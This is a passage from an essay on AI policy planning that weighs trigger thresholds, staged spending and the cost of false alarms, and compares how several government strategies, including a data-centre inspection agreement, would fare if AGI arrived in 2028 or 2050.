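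Danzig's advice to speed up decisions looks very valuable here, because cutting the preparation time from 24 months to 12 raises the trigger from 1% of the dangerous level to 10%, where it's much easier to tell whether the danger is real. Doing the slow work in advance has the same effect. *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding of RAND's research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes.

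The amount of warning people expect also affects what they want to do with it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after a supposed AGI breakthrough. Their advice depended on how long they thought the government had to respond, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

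### The cost of acting too early

A trigger set at a hundredth of the dangerous level will produce false alarms. The ability might stop growing at 5% of that level, or keep improving only at tasks that don't matter for security. A government that had already acted would have done so needlessly, and officials might take the next alarm less seriously.

Sarma and colleagues warn that hasty regulation can favour large companies over new ones, hold back open-source developers and hamper people who use AI for defence. It can also discourage research, and the lost discoveries can't be counted. They add that people can use the danger of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution, since even a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh the precaution's drawbacks. A mistaken forecast could also set off a needless race between governments.

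One way to limit these costs is to prepare in stages, which follows from Danzig's advice to delay some decisions. For the earlier measure that costs 4 and saves 10, the government might spend 1 in the first year and 3 in the second. If it could learn after the first year whether the danger was real, it would spend the other 3 only when it needed to. Starting would then be worthwhile if the chance of danger was above one in seven, or about 14%, compared with 40% for committing the whole sum from the start, so the people who say 15% and 60% would again agree, at least about starting.

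In practice, the evidence after a year would be less clear. An ability that started at 1% of the dangerous level would have reached 10%, so officials would know that the trend had continued but not whether it would last. The true threshold is therefore somewhere between 14% and 40%. Staging also works only if the first year's work is useful without a commitment to a second year, which is true of training inspectors but not of signing a treaty.

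### AGI in 2028 or 2050

None of these plans would turn out equally well for both dates. The table gives the likely result of starting each of them now.

| Plan | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Danzig's adaptable equipment | Most of the reforms come too late, though faster purchasing could help | The armed forces replace short-lived equipment several times as AI improves |
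| Triggers | The first reviews begin almost at once | Officials face years of possible false alarms |
| Rideout | The country has only partly strengthened its defences | Resilience helps against many other threats in the meantime |
| Eight worlds | Officials need the plans for the superintelligence worlds immediately | They have to redraw the diagram several times |
| Plan A | The governments have about two years to agree and set up inspections | The agreement may collapse before anyone needs it |

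Plan A is the most sensitive to the date. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about 25 months from now. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for checking data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Even if engineers began today, that would leave little time to install it. Negotiators could work in parallel, but New START took about a year even though the two sides had decades of practice. If 2028 is right, governments may have to settle for simpler steps that Kokotajlo also supports, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research.

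A strategist faced with AGI in 2028 would have to rely on whatever flexibility the government already had. Retraining schemes and new purchasing systems take years to create, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their own recommendations would not produce results in time. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize what they can finish quickly. Here the forecaster has an advantage over someone who refuses to consider dates, because only a person who takes 2028 seriously has a reason to choose a six-month project over a better one that takes five years.

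If AGI arrives in 2050, the strategists' plan looks better. Governments could watch AI develop, buy new equipment every few years and respond to job losses as they appeared. Alexander understates the harm of having acted on Plan A when he writes that if AI brings only modest innovations by the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". The two countries would have spent years inspecting each other's data centres and controlling the chip trade. A limit on AI's abilities might also have held back useful products, though one set far above what anyone can build would do little harm.

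A plan that has to last until 2050 must also allow for changing rivals. Danzig repeats an American military document's summary of how a British strategist would have seen the world early in the last century. In 1900 the likely enemy was France. By 1910 France was an ally and the enemy was Germany. By 1920 Britain had defeated Germany and was in a naval race with the United States and Japan, both recent allies. Plan A and the eight worlds both treat China as America's main competitor, which is a safe assumption for 2028 but a much weaker one for 2050.
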